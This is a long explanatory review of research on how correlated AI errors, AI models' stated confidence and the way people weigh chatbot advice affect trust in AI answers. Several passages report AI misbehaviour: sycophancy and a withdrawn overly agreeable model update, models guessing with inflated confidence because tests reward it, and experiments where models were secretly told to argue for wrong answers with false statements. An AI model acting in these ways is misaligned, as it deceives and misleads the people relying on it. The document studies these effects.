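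A Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. Coincidence is a very unlikely explanation, so users can't rely on brand names to identify separate sources.

Shared errors also make AI systems poor judges of each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the method overestimated models less accurate than the grader, because it marked the mistakes they shared with the grader as correct. It underestimated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong wherever the grader had made a mistake.

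Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested majority voting among fifteen models on 305 multiple-choice questions, without internet access. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

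Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is true only for someone who already knows which model is best, since the majority beat eleven of the fifteen models. The models' average accuracy was about 75%. If models with that average had made independent mistakes, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time, so voting lost well over half of its possible gain because the models' mistakes were not independent.

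They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and take this to mean that the models collectively know the answers. But with four options per question, at least one of fifteen people guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% figure is no evidence of collective knowledge.

### Asking again, and letting models debate

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested fifteen models on 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. The models gave about 2.5 million answers. The researchers measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1.

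Averaging thirty answers from the same model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%. If the thirty answers had been as likely to be too high as too low on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. The answers varied independently of one another, but this variation was small compared with the error all thirty shared. Making the models answer more randomly quadrupled the spread in one test but changed the error of the average by about 1% at most.

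Teams of five copies of a model debated by reading one another's answers and revising their own over two further rounds. The typical spread within a team fell by 93%, but the shared part of the error changed by less than 1%. Models that revised their answers without seeing any others improved about as much as those that debated. A user who sees five AI agents reach a consensus should therefore give it about as much weight as the answers they gave before conferring.

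Mixing models helped more. A team of five different models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams made of copies of each model. Still, none of the 4,928 mixtures the researchers tried was significantly better than a team made of copies of the most accurate model. All fifteen models were fairly small and had extended reasoning switched off, so the results may not apply to the strongest current systems.

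### Spiro's three studies

Spiro also investigated whether AI systems share forecasting errors and whether people have begun to absorb them.

The first study compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the 568 old Metaculus questions mentioned earlier. The errors correlated at 0.77 on average, and at 0.82 for the closest pair. The average was 0.78 after removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points. Spiro concludes that the models work like "a single oracle with noise", and that three of them are worth about 1.3 independent forecasters. The formula gives 1.2 for three sources, and 1.3 is the upper limit for any number of sources at this correlation.

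The second study tested whether AI had influenced human forecasters. It used 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first after January 2023. The crowd had moved towards the AI models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20, but it had also moved towards the truth, as crowds do when news arrives. After adjusting for that, a gap of ten percentage points between the AI and the crowd was associated with the crowd moving only 0.2 points further towards the AI, which was not statistically significant.

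The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small, so it can't rule one out. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.3 points away from the AI to 0.7 points towards it, which makes a large effect unlikely. However, Spiro measured the AI's pull with models released after the period in question. People who consulted ChatGPT in early 2023 used an older model, which may have pulled them in other directions. Metaculus forecasters are also experienced, and the site takes the median of their forecasts, which would hardly move if a few people copied a chatbot.

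Spiro's third study compared average errors by subject. Before ChatGPT's launch, the human crowd overestimated on much the same subjects as the AI models, with a correlation of 0.87. On technology questions, the crowd's estimates were too high by 25.0 points and the models' by 24.9. After the launch, the correlation was −0.28. Spiro suggests that the models learned existing human biases from their training text, so a model may confirm the mistake of a person who consults it.

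That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The correlations rest on only five subjects, the later period has 60 questions, and the change between periods was not statistically significant. About three-quarters of the questions came from before the launch, so if Spiro calculated the AI pattern from all the questions, it would resemble the earlier human pattern partly because both depend on how the same events turned out.

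### What a correlation of 0.77 shows

Shared outcomes also affect Spiro's main result. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. When two models forecast the same event, the same outcome is subtracted from both forecasts, so their errors will correlate even if the forecasts are unrelated.

Suppose half of all events happen, and two people write down random numbers between 0 and 1 as their forecasts without reading the questions. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the random numbers a variance of 0.083. The correlation between the two people's errors is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.083), or 0.75, which is almost as high as Spiro's figure.

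The same thing happens with good forecasters. Suppose two people with entirely separate evidence each forecast either 80% or 20%, and each is on the right side of 50% four times out of five. Their Brier scores are 0.16, about the same as Claude's in Spiro's data. Their errors average −0.32 when the event happens and +0.32 when it doesn't, so the covariance of their errors is 0.32², or 0.10. Dividing by the variance of 0.16 gives a correlation of 0.64.

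The formula would give 31 such forecasters an effective number of about 1.5 sources. This is correct for their plain average, which stays too cautious however many forecasters join. But a listener who followed the majority of the 31 would be right more than 99.9% of the time, so an effective number calculated from these errors can greatly understate what a group knows.

Spiro's 0.77 is higher than 0.64, and all three models said yes too often, so they probably share some mistakes, but the 0.77 can't show how many. A better test would calculate the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't. That correlation would be zero in both examples above. This test would still be imperfect, because two forecasters who both knew the exact chance of every event would have identical errors without making any mistakes.

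The comparison with people is also shaky. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual error correlation between human forecasters, citing a 2014 paper by Mannes and colleagues. But two independent forecasters with Brier scores of 0.16 would reach 0.64 on Spiro's measure, so the human range probably comes from a different measure or a different kind of question. The economists' 0.6 and 0.8 are closer to the AI figure and, like it, include the effect of shared outcomes.

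*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) reports even higher figures for people, from 0.60 among *Time* magazine staff forecasting its advertising pages to as much as 0.97 in sports forecasting. But it analyzes correlations between experts' estimates, which are high whenever everyone tracks the truth. The cleanest comparison would give people and AI systems the same questions and use the same measure for both.

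This objection applies less to the Fermi figure of 0.59, though the models' errors there also depend on the true answers. All the models guessed too high on small quantities and too low on large ones. When Fortuna and Bertalanič removed that trend, the models' average errors on each question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69, so most of the correlation had some other cause.

Spiro's models are also old, and they answered without searching the web. Newer systems that search could find different evidence, or they could all find the same page. If the pattern that Kim and colleagues found continues, better models will make fewer mistakes but share more of those that remain.

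### Looking for independence

As Goldman noted, a second expert can add evidence by running a separate experiment or looking for objections that the first expert missed. So a reviewer who has read the original report can still be useful, provided they would have said so if the report were wrong.

Different evidence is usually the most valuable thing to look for. In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert forms a weighted average of the available information, with some random error. How much the experts agree depends heavily on how correlated the pieces of information are. One analyst might track flu through emergency visits for fever and another through sales of cough medicine. Their evidence seems separate, but a wave of some other respiratory virus would mislead both.

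Combining sources that use different methods can help even when they rely on the same evidence. A statistical model and a doctor may use the same admissions data but make different mistakes. A less accurate source can even be the better addition if its mistakes are different. Suppose the first source has an average squared error of 100. Averaging it with an equally accurate source whose errors have a 0.9 correlation with its own reduces the average squared error to 95. Averaging it instead with a source that has an average squared error of 150, but an error correlation of only 0.1, reduces it to 69.

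It also helps to check where each source got its information. Four news stories may all come from one press release, and three chatbots may have drawn on the same web page. A user can ask each chatbot for its sources and open them, or give each one different documents to work from.

Suppose the hospital manager from the previous section asks two more chatbots about next winter's flu season, and both say 80%, like the first. Averaging all three with the specialist's 60% and the crowd's 70% gives 74%. If the chatbots all relied on the same forecast, the manager should count them as one source, which lowers the average to 70%. The specialist may also have asked a chatbot before answering. If so, her 60% is still informative, because she saw 80% and disagreed. But she may have moved her estimate toward the chatbot's, so the manager should ask what she thought before she looked.

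## What a source's stated confidence is worth

When a doctor says she is certain, her certainty gives the patient evidence beyond her answer only if she expresses it more often when she is right than when she is wrong.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and says "I'm sure" about 60 of the right answers. If it also says "I'm sure" about 15 of the 20 wrong answers, a user should ignore the phrase, because 80% of the answers are right with or without it. If it says "I'm sure" about only 5 of the wrong answers, 92% of the answers with the phrase are right (60 of 65), compared with 57% of the others (20 of 35).

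A source can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. The forecaster who gave every flu season a 25% chance of being severe could be calibrated, but the forecasts didn't show which seasons were more likely to be severe. Researchers measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random right answer came with more confidence than a random wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

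In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) reviewed studies in which the AUC on factual questions was usually between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.71 that was wrong 25% of the time. To cut its errors to 5% by not answering when its confidence was low, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%.

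### Internal probabilities, percentages and tone

An LLM writes by giving a probability to every possible next fragment of text. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probabilities of the letters A to D. For short answers, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) showed a model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability of "true". Researchers can check the calibration of these probabilities as they would a forecaster's.

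Users of ordinary chatbots rarely see these internal probabilities. The probabilities also become misleading when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Once the model has written "so the answer should be C", it assigns C a very high probability, however weak the reasoning was.

Anyone can ask a chatbot to give a percentage for how confident it is in each of its answers, then compare those percentages with how often the answers are right. The chatbot generates the percentage as text, like the rest of its reply, so it may not match the probability the model assigns internally to the answer. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for GPT-4o and two Llama models. The stated percentages tended to be lower and were often slightly better calibrated.

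Tone is harder to check because it isn't a number. Steyvers and colleagues had people read a model's answers and estimate the chance that each was right, then compared those estimates with the model's actual accuracy. Yona and colleagues suggest comparing the wording with the model's consistency. "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might give a conflicting one. This is easier to achieve than knowing the truth, but a model can repeat the same mistake every time. In the Fermi problems discussed earlier, repeated answers from one model shared nearly all of their error.

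### Why models sound surer than they should

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame much of the problem on the tests that developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model asked for a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it guesses and no chance if it admits ignorance. Developers want high scores, so they favour models that guess. Kalai and colleagues asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

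They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and taking away t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects to score:

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

A model's expected score from answering is above zero only when its chance of being right, p, is greater than the confidence threshold, t. With a threshold of 75%, a correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses 3, and "I don't know" scores 0. A model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should say "I don't know".

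The argument explains why models guess, but it is weaker at explaining why they overstate their confidence. A right-or-wrong test wouldn't penalise a model for adding "but I'm only 30% sure". Training on human approval may explain more of the overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after it had learned to predict text. It was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards answers people prefer. Michael and colleagues suggest that this stage may teach models to sound confident if people prefer confident replies. Neither paper isolates that cause by experiment.

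The same training can produce sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues studied data in which people had chosen between two replies, and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of their choice. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it had made the model too agreeable. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback.

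Sycophancy also makes a chatbot's confidence less informative. A user who writes "I'm fairly sure it's B" may get an emphatic yes and not realize that the chatbot is reflecting the user's own confidence.

### Measurements of current models

Michael and colleagues tested eleven models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. In one set, the models had to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and state the chance that the guess was correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true chance came from US life tables.

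In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested newer models on questions about a folder of invented financial documents and on an easier quiz about charts.

| Models and task | Average stated confidence | Right | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven models, all questions | 88% | 79% | Michael and colleagues |
| Eleven models, age at death within 1 year | 34% | 10% | Michael and colleagues |
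| Eleven models, age at death within 20 years | 81% | 92% | Michael and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, documents | About 98% | About 82% | Sánchez |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, charts | 98% | 97% | Sánchez |
| Claude Fable 5, charts | 89% | 97% | Sánchez |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, charts | 98% | 84% | Sánchez |

The models in the first three rows were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people. It may need no special explanation, because confidence that only loosely follows difficulty will be too high when accuracy falls and too low when accuracy rises.

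GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was about the same on charts and documents, although it made far more mistakes on the documents. A user who saw "98%" couldn't have told which kind of question the model was more likely to get wrong. Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the documents. There were only 41 document questions, each asked three times, and Sánchez found that several of the paper's conclusions depended on how the automatic grader matched answers.

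ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave fifteen models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some were puzzles or calculations. Others were nearly impossible to answer from memory, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103 (lower is better), and the one human tester scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 that anyone would expect from guessing at random and always saying 25%. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was among the newest.

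The human and the best models had nearly the same Brier score, but that score depends on how often answers are right as well as on how informative the stated confidence is. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence in every answer. The human was right 70.5% of the time and would have scored 0.208 by always stating 70.5%. Varying their confidence from question to question cut the human's score by half and Gemini's by a little over a quarter. The human's confidence therefore seems to have been more informative, though one volunteer with a minute per question is a weak basis for comparing people with machines.

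A model's stated confidence can also match its accuracy at one level of confidence and not at others. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's confidence and accuracy on proof tasks differed by an average of 12 percentage points. The gap was under 1 point at its highest confidence level but about 50 points at another. Gemini 3 was the second-best model at the tasks but had an average gap of 27 points.

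### An underconfident forecaster

In *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. FutureSearch found what may be the same tendency in a forecasting agent built on that model. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz 2026) describes a question from October 2025 about whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's mayoral election. The agent multiplied the 1.1 million primary votes by the usual ratio of 1.22 and got 1.34 million, but then called the ratio unstable and gave a 25% chance. More than 2 million people voted.

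In another case, the agent described how the UN Security Council might adopt a ceasefire resolution without an American veto, cited a precedent, and gave this an 8% chance. The Council adopted such a resolution the next month in the way the agent had described.

An estimate of 1.34 million is barely over the threshold, so the agent's own calculations supported a forecast somewhat above 50%, far from certainty. The cases came from an audit of 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, so they show that an agent's number can contradict its analysis, but not how often. Schwarz advises watching for such contradictions, since the analysis is sometimes better than the conclusion.

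### How people judge confidence

In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) had people watch a person or a robot choose which of two noisy images contained a faint pattern. The observers then rated how confident the agent seemed, from 0 to 100. They gave higher ratings to faster choices. They also rated the robot at 54 and the person at 46, although both agents' choices and response times were generated from the same data.

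The gap was smaller when the task was to say which of two countries had more people (63 against 59). There was no overall difference for recognising emotions in faces, perhaps because people don't expect machines to be good at that. In a further experiment, observers first saw one algorithm do better than another, and they kept rating the one that had done better as more confident after the two had become equally accurate.

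People usually hesitate over hard questions, so the speed of a person's answer can be a sensible clue to how much to trust it. A chatbot's speed depends on things such as how busy the company's computers are and whether the model reasons before answering. Longer reasoning can improve accuracy, as with the two GPT-5.1 forecasters on Metaculus, so a quick answer may deserve less trust.

Delays can make an answer seem better or worse. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (2020) reports seven studies in which people judged slow predictions to be less accurate if they came from an algorithm, and more accurate if they came from a person. But NYU's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better* describes an experiment in which short delays made a chatbot seem more thoughtful and useful. According to Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better*,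 the experiment's 240 participants preferred replies that took 9 or 20 seconds to ones that took 2, even when the content was identical and the delay was therefore no sign of quality. Perhaps people treat a forecasting program as a calculator and a chatbot as someone thinking.

Steyvers and colleagues measured how much information is lost between a model and its reader. The internal probabilities of three older models separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' explanations achieved about 0.59 to 0.60, and on multiple-choice questions they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting mistakes.

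The researchers also had the models write versions that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They then looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In those cases, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers were no more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so even when they rightly doubted the model, they had no better answer to give. Someone able to look up the doubtful answers might have gained more.

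### Experiments with confidence displays

For *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, saw an "AI" system's advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The "AI" was a script that gave the right answer to half of the puzzles. On eight puzzles the label was helpful, with high confidence on right advice or low confidence on wrong advice. On seven the label was misleading, with high confidence on wrong advice or low confidence on right advice. On five it was medium.

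Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with helpful labels and by 2 points on those with misleading ones. The misleading labels caused errors in both directions. When wrong advice came with high confidence, more people gave up an answer that had been right, though most still kept it. When right advice came with low confidence, people who had started with a wrong answer were more likely to keep it (under-deference) than to switch.

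The experiment by Fregosi and colleagues compares two extremes. Advice labelled high-confidence was always right in the condition they call calibrated and always wrong in the one they call miscalibrated, and no real system is so consistent. The conditions also used different puzzles, so differences in difficulty could account for part of the gap in results. All the advice was labelled, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without labels.

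Participants also rated the advice's usefulness on a four-point scale. High-confidence advice averaged 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87, while advice with helpful labels averaged 2.21 and advice with misleading ones 2.09. If customers reward advice more for sounding confident than for stating its confidence accurately, developers have a commercial reason to leave their models sounding confident.

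Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested how finely a display should mark uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from an LLM, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words. Everyone could open links or search the web.

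Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, and the increase was about as large for wrong answers as for right ones. Scores for each step left agreement unchanged, but people checked less often, opening a link on 32% of questions rather than 56% and searching the web on 25% rather than 34%. Accuracy was 66% with no display, 65% with either shading or step scores, and 62% with a single score, but these differences were not statistically significant.

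The fall in checking is worrying because participants seem to have relied on the scores instead, and the model that produced them may have been overconfident. But the displays differed in more than granularity. The word shading used the model's internal probabilities, while the other two displays used percentages the model had stated. A word can have a low probability just because the model might have chosen a synonym, which is no reason to doubt the fact.

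### What a confident expert stands to lose

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites several studies in which people were more likely to seek advice from human advisers who seemed confident. But an expert who is confidently wrong can lose credibility. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Tenney and colleagues found that mock jurors at first believed a confident witness more. Once the jurors learned of an error, they put more trust in a witness who had been unsure about that point. A surgeon who expects patients and colleagues to remember her mistakes therefore has a reason to say she is certain only when she is.

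Confident sources lose credibility for their mistakes only if people find out about them. *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) found that confident but inaccurate advisers lost credibility when people saw how accurate they were. When that information was missing or cost money, confident advisers were persuasive whether or not they were accurate, and people were less interested in paying to check them. This may be how the much-quoted experts in Tetlock's study kept their audiences.

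Kalai and colleagues note that people learn to express uncertainty outside school, by facing the consequences of their errors, while developers mostly judge models by exams. A developer can lose customers over a chatbot's errors, but each customer sees only a few errors and may not recognise them. Sánchez notes that when an analyst signs a report based on an AI's answer, the analyst is the one held accountable for it.

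Users can partly replace a source's reputation with their own record of its accuracy. A tax adviser testing a chatbot on fifty closed cases could ask it to state its confidence in each answer as a percentage. If it says 95% for forty answers and gets eight of those wrong, she should read its "95%" as about 80% on similar questions. If it also gets eight of the ten less confident answers right, she has no reason yet to pay attention to its stated confidence.

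## How people weight AI advice and what corrects them

Most people who consult a chatbot have no closed cases to test it on, so they decide case by case how far to follow it. Psychologists study such decisions with the judge-advisor experiment. A participant, the "judge", answers a question, sees an adviser's answer, and then gives a final answer. If the answers are numbers, researchers can measure how far the judge moved:

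Weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a hospital manager expects 200 flu admissions next month, an AI system predicts 320, and she revises her estimate to 240. The original estimates were 120 apart and she moved 40 toward the AI's, so her weight on advice is 33%. It would have been 0% if she had ignored the AI and 100% if she had adopted its number.

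A 2006 review by Bonaccio and Dalal found that people usually move only about a third of the way from their own estimate toward a human adviser's, when averaging the two would be more accurate (cited in Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*).

The habit of giving advice a weight of a third does little harm when the adviser is as accurate as the manager, but it wastes much of the value of a much more accurate adviser. If the manager's errors and the AI's are independent and neither tends to estimate too high or too low, the best weight for the AI's estimate is her average squared error divided by the sum of hers and the AI's. When both are 100, the best weight is 50%, which reduces the average squared error to 50, while a weight of a third reduces it to 56. When hers is 100 and the AI's is 25, the best weight is 80%,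 which reduces it to 20, while a weight of a third reduces it only to 47.

An average weight can also hide what individuals do. The average is 33% whether everyone moves a third of the way toward the advice or a third of the group adopts it completely and the rest ignore it. Yes-or-no questions have no halfway point, so researchers count how often people who initially disagreed with the adviser switch to its answer.

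### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two well-known papers seem to contradict each other about whether people trust machines too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were less willing to rely on a statistical model after watching it make forecasts, including mistakes, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

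Most of the difference is probably due to what the participants had seen. Those who avoided the algorithm had watched it fail, while those who preferred it were mostly judging it by reputation. The kind of task matters too. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, note that people often prefer algorithms for structured tasks, but personal decisions are less structured. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people chose between AI advisers for everyday dilemmas. They declined an adviser 12% of the time when they would only consult it, and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf.

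### Advisers that are always right or always wrong

Both papers are about algorithms that give an answer without an argument. A chatbot can also argue for its answer, which might make its errors easier to spot or easier to believe. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments.

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and stated their confidence. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a real billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. Participants got only about half the questions right. Each then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

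The adviser was usually a language model with secret instructions to argue for a particular answer, using false statements if needed. It argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the right answer after every conversation, and others never did. The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

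| Experiment and fifth question | Feedback | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one the participant was unsure of | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: one the participant was unsure of | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: one the participant was sure of, and right about | Yes | 67% | | 21% |
| 3: the same | No | 38% | | 48% |
| 4: one the participant was sure of, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | |
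| 4: the same, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | |

With feedback, people followed the adviser with the better record more often. Without feedback, the difference associated with the adviser's record (38% versus 48%) could easily be chance. The third experiment is the best evidence for this because the researchers randomly assigned people to feedback or no feedback.

The 67% switching rate reflects a sensible choice, though it looks like gullibility because the adviser was arguing for a wrong answer. These participants had just learned that the adviser had been right four times out of four, while two of their own four confident answers had been wrong. Switching led them to a wrong answer because the researchers had changed the adviser's instructions. The 21% rate is harder to defend. Those participants had seen the adviser get everything wrong, so its disagreement should have made them surer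 of their own answer.

The result without feedback also needs careful interpretation, because the experiment prevented participants from judging an adviser by whether it was right about things they already knew, as people often can with a stranger. For the first four conversations, the researchers picked two questions that the participant had answered confidently and correctly, and two answered confidently but wrongly. An adviser who was always right and one who was always wrong therefore each agreed with the participant twice, so participants could identify the bad adviser only by the quality of the arguments.

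During the first four conversations of the third experiment, when people had no feedback, advisers who disagreed with them changed their minds 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 48% when arguing for a falsehood. But people who had resisted several false arguments were no less likely to follow the same adviser on the next question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

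Older experiments found that people could sometimes recognise a bad adviser without feedback. Jones and colleagues describe one in which advisers estimated the years of historical events. A single answer dating the US Constitution to 1450 reveals much more ignorance than a single wrong choice between two options.

People also acted on advice they said they distrusted. In the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet followed it 61% of the time on the last question. They were so unsure about that question that about 40% would have switched by chance.

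### AI advisers compared with human ones

In the fourth experiment, some advisers were other participants. Across all five conversations, people ended up with the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time, including conversations in which the adviser agreed with them from the start. In first conversations, before either kind of adviser had a track record, people who disagreed with their adviser ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50% of the time.

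The human advisers had taken the same quiz, knew no more than the people they were advising, and had to argue against their own first answer about half the time. The AI was well informed, and it wrote messages four times as long and used far more mathematics. So the result doesn't show that people would prefer a chatbot's advice to a physicist's.

This experiment shows something like both appreciation of AI advice and aversion to it. Among advisers that were right half the time, the AI's success in disagreements fell from 74% in the first conversation to 55% in the last, while the human advisers' fell from 50% to 45%. The AI lost most of its large initial advantage once people saw its mistakes. An AI with a perfect record gained little, because people already trusted it highly. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) reports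 a similar result from a course-planning simulation with 157 people. A human adviser's mistake lowered trust in that adviser, but an AI that visibly caught the mistake gained no trust.

The percentages in these experiments probably don't carry over to ordinary use. The first three used psychology students at one American university, nobody earned anything for being right, and participants had only five short conversations with the adviser. The models, GPT-4.5 and then GPT-5, are now old. Their advice was also meant to persuade, whereas an ordinary chatbot's mistakes are mostly unintended. The more general finding, that people need to learn the outcomes before they adjust, fits the other studies below.

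### "Cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where people hand over one step but keep control of the reasoning. Their experiments used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

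In the first experiment, 238 people could consult a chatbot beside each puzzle, and 121 had no chatbot. Participants did not know that the chatbot gave the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. Those with the chatbot opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

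The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence. It gave the same wrong answers that people tend to reach by themselves, so somebody who worked through the puzzle and made the usual mistake would count as having surrendered. Accuracy is a better measure:

| | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, and wrong | 31.5% |

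Wrong advice lowered people's scores by about 14 percentage points, and right advice raised them by 25. If half the chatbot's answers had been right, people would have scored about 51%, still better than without it. If they kept responding in the same way, any chatbot that was right more than about 36% of the time would have helped them.

The 71% also shows that people often deferred to the chatbot too little, since anyone who copied it on those puzzles would have scored 100%. Most of the loss came from people who never opened it. But they couldn't know when it would be right, and a chatbot that is wrong half the time isn't worth copying on every question.

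People with access to the chatbot were more confident in their answers (77% compared with 65%), and getting more wrong advice didn't significantly lower their confidence. Those who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. Jones and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as more expert did better on the initial quiz but were no harder to talk out of their answers. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

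### Giving up "I don't know"

People can also decline to answer a hard question. Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether AI changes this in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. They wanted the AI to be wrong, so they picked details that people rarely write about online, and the model they used was almost always wrong.

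People in the first experiment declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask it. In a repeat with prepared answers, the rate fell from 44% to 3%. The drop was about as large when the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI answers do above many search results.

Across the groups that had no money at stake, right answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. People with AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, people with no money at stake and no AI rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average and were right 28% of the time. Those with AI averaged 76 and were right 10% of the time.

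Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice can't have been sensible delegation, because the advice was wrong. But the participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail. Three newer chatbots often got most of the same questions right, though all three failed the hardest one. Someone who doesn't know the colour of a cartoon turtle has a good reason to stop saying "I don't know" after getting an answer from a source that is usually right about such things. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't measure how often people accept wrong answers from a chatbot that is usually right.

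The rise in confidence is more worrying, because the AI's answer made people much surer without giving them any way to check it. Three of the experiments paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, while participants who declined to answer neither gained nor lost money. At the rates in the third experiment, a person without AI would lose about 3 cents over the six questions, and a person with AI about 36 cents.

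### Quiz players who mostly got it right

Experienced users in a setting they know well can do much better. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and worked with 16 AI systems. For part of each game, the team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer.

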